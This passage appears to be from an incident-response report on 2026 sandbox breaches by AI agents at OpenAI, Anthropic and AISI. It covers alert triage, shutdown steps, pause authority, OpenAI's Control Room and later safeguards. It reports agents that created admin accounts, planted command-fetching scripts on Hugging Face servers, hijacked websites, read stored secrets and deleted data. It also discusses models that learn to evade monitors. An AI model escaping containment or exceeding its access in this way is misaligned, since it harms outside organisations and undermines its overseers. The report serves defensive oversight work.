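A second reviewer helps a great deal. If it passes on 1% of the false alerts and 90% of the correct ones, people receive 141 false alerts and 54 correct ones. About 28% of the alerts are then correct, and reviewing them all takes about 33 hours. However, the second reviewer also discards six correct alerts. The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make different mistakes, which may not hold if both read the same misleading explanation from the agent.

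Grouping alerts by run saves more time, because a person can judge ten alerts from one run together. It also makes sense to let only precise rules stop a run without review. A rule that fires when a process reaches a forbidden address should produce almost no false alarms if the operator listed the addresses correctly.

### Shutting down a run

Once responders decide to stop a run, they should work in roughly this order:

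1. **Stop the workload and its descendants.** Cutting off the model prevents new instructions but leaves running programs alone. On Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI's agents had installed a script that fetched commands every five seconds. In the repair job, the operator should stop the harness and then freeze the run's control group, which halts every process, including `cache-server`, without erasing its memory.
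2. **Cut egress.** This blocks anything the first step missed. If one switch closes the sandbox's network faster than responders can find the processes, they should use it first.
3. **Revoke credentials.** Responders have to disable every key the run could use and every account it created. On 20 July OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that its models had made. One of them had been active for eight hours.
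4. **Preserve records.** Logs, disks and memory have to be copied before anybody rebuilds the system. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face from preserved files. The copies belong somewhere that no agent can read, since agents in a later run had reused material left by earlier ones.
5. **Search other runs.** A flaw that one agent found may have helped others. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported all workloads for the model family behind the attack as shut down, but on 29 July they found and stopped one more version that was receiving a little traffic.
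6. **Notify those affected.** Outsiders need to know which of their systems and passwords are at risk, so the first message should not wait for a full investigation. Anthropic identified its July incidents on a Friday and contacted the three organisations on the Monday. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the credentials.

Telling the public about a crossing is a separate decision. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*, OpenAI chose not to disclose that its agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and other sites until Reuters reported it.

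Stopping a model quickly is difficult when researchers run many kinds of job with different code. In November, OpenAI introduced Control Room, a central service that can stop any of these jobs. In *Stopped in 35 secs*, Raj (2026) explains that each job gets an identifier, and that the software running the model checks with Control Room whether that job may continue. After a stop order, the model can produce output for at most 35 more seconds, because the software briefly stores earlier permissions. If Control Room fails, requests to the model are refused.

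Control Room works where the model runs, so it doesn't depend on researchers remembering to include it in their own code. It covers the first half of step 1, but responders still have to deal with the processes, network connections and credentials that the model leaves behind.

### Who can order a pause

The person on call must be able to stop a run without first finding its owner or a senior manager. A monitor should also be able to stop a run when a crossing is unambiguous. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that the model monitoring OpenAI's frontier training can trigger Control Room to stop a job.

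Restarting a run should require more justification than stopping one. Before the tests resumed on 7 July, someone should have had to show that responders knew every route the agents had used and had asked the teams that saw the earlier signs. OpenAI's new protocol is supposed to define who may pause a run, isolate systems and approve a restart.

Responders often have to decide before they know whether an alert is real. If *p* is the probability that it is, a pause is worthwhile when

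```
p × harm avoided by pausing > cost of pausing
```

If the harm would be 100 times as great as the disruption from a pause, responders should pause whenever *p* is above 1%. In the worked example, that means pausing for alerts that pass the second reviewer (28%) but not for every raw alert (0.4%). A pause that preserves the run's state causes little disruption, and much of the harm may fall on people who never agreed to the test.

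OpenAI's 30-minute rule, announced in August, applies to the most severe alerts. The people who receive the page are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. They do not have to prove that an attack is under way.

If the alert on 19 July had paged somebody immediately, the rule would have required a pause by about 12:33, two hours before agents read the stored secrets. The rule might also have helped on 27 June, because responders had confirmed that the activity was real. But it covers only the most severe alerts, and someone who thought the run could safely continue might not have rated a port sweep that severe. OpenAI is writing a list of triggers for each severity level, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised coordination between runs. These definitions matter as much as the deadline because they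 determine which alerts it applies to.

The 30 minutes also start only when somebody receives the page. OpenAI aims to send a notification within 30 minutes of concerning activity surfacing, and its planned reviews may be up to 30 minutes apart. If every stage took its full time, an agent could have about an hour and a half before a pause. That is far better than 11 days, but an agent deleted PocketOS's data in nine seconds, so fast, irreversible actions still have to be prevented.

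### Changes since the incidents

The three organisations have announced many changes, some finished and some only intended. The table gives the latest status each has described, which dates from November for OpenAI and from August for Anthropic and AISI.

| | In place | Planned or unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Monitoring of all internal deployments that use tools; Control Room across its research systems; no live internet access in frontier training | Reviews at least every 30 minutes; stopping a job with no delay; fully automatic shutdown for severe problems |
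| Anthropic | The blocking classifier in internal cybersecurity tests and a modified version in training; stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests; new practices for outside testers | Repairs to misconfigured sandboxes; an updated classifier for some training environments; controls against employees accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards |
| AISI | A specific justification for giving agents internet access | Live monitoring that can flag or block actions; finer network controls for cybersecurity exercises; checks that tasks are solvable; an audit of past tests |

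OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the July incident showed why the company should not rely on sandboxing alone. Before the incident, OpenAI was already monitoring much of its internal coding work and many of its training runs, but not the evaluations in which the attack began. The new system has also led to disruptive decisions. After September's breach, for example, training of OpenAI's most powerful models did not resume until 1 October.

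Anthropic's security work had a similar gap. It had largely missed evaluations, especially those run by outside companies, although Anthropic monitored some high-risk ones live. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards to confirm that the sandbox is closed before each evaluation. It also asks them to run a monitor that is given the permitted scope, and that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the agent goes outside that scope. Testers should also have the model try to escape beforehand, under close supervision and preferably inside a second sandbox. Prompts should tell the model "You should not access the internet", which remains valid even if the network turns out to be open.

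A model that loses reward whenever a monitor catches it during training may learn to avoid being caught. Anthropic modified its training classifier to avoid creating that incentive. Most of the company's reinforcement learning, in which models learn from rewards, had resumed by the end of August, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for manual review or the updated classifier.

Almost all the evidence that these changes work comes from the organisations that made them. Wijk and colleagues examined the agents' behaviour at OpenAI, but their agreement with the company excluded its safeguards, its investigation process and its planned fixes. METR's investigation at Anthropic initially runs for eight weeks. Employees may share confidential information with METR, which can also read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.
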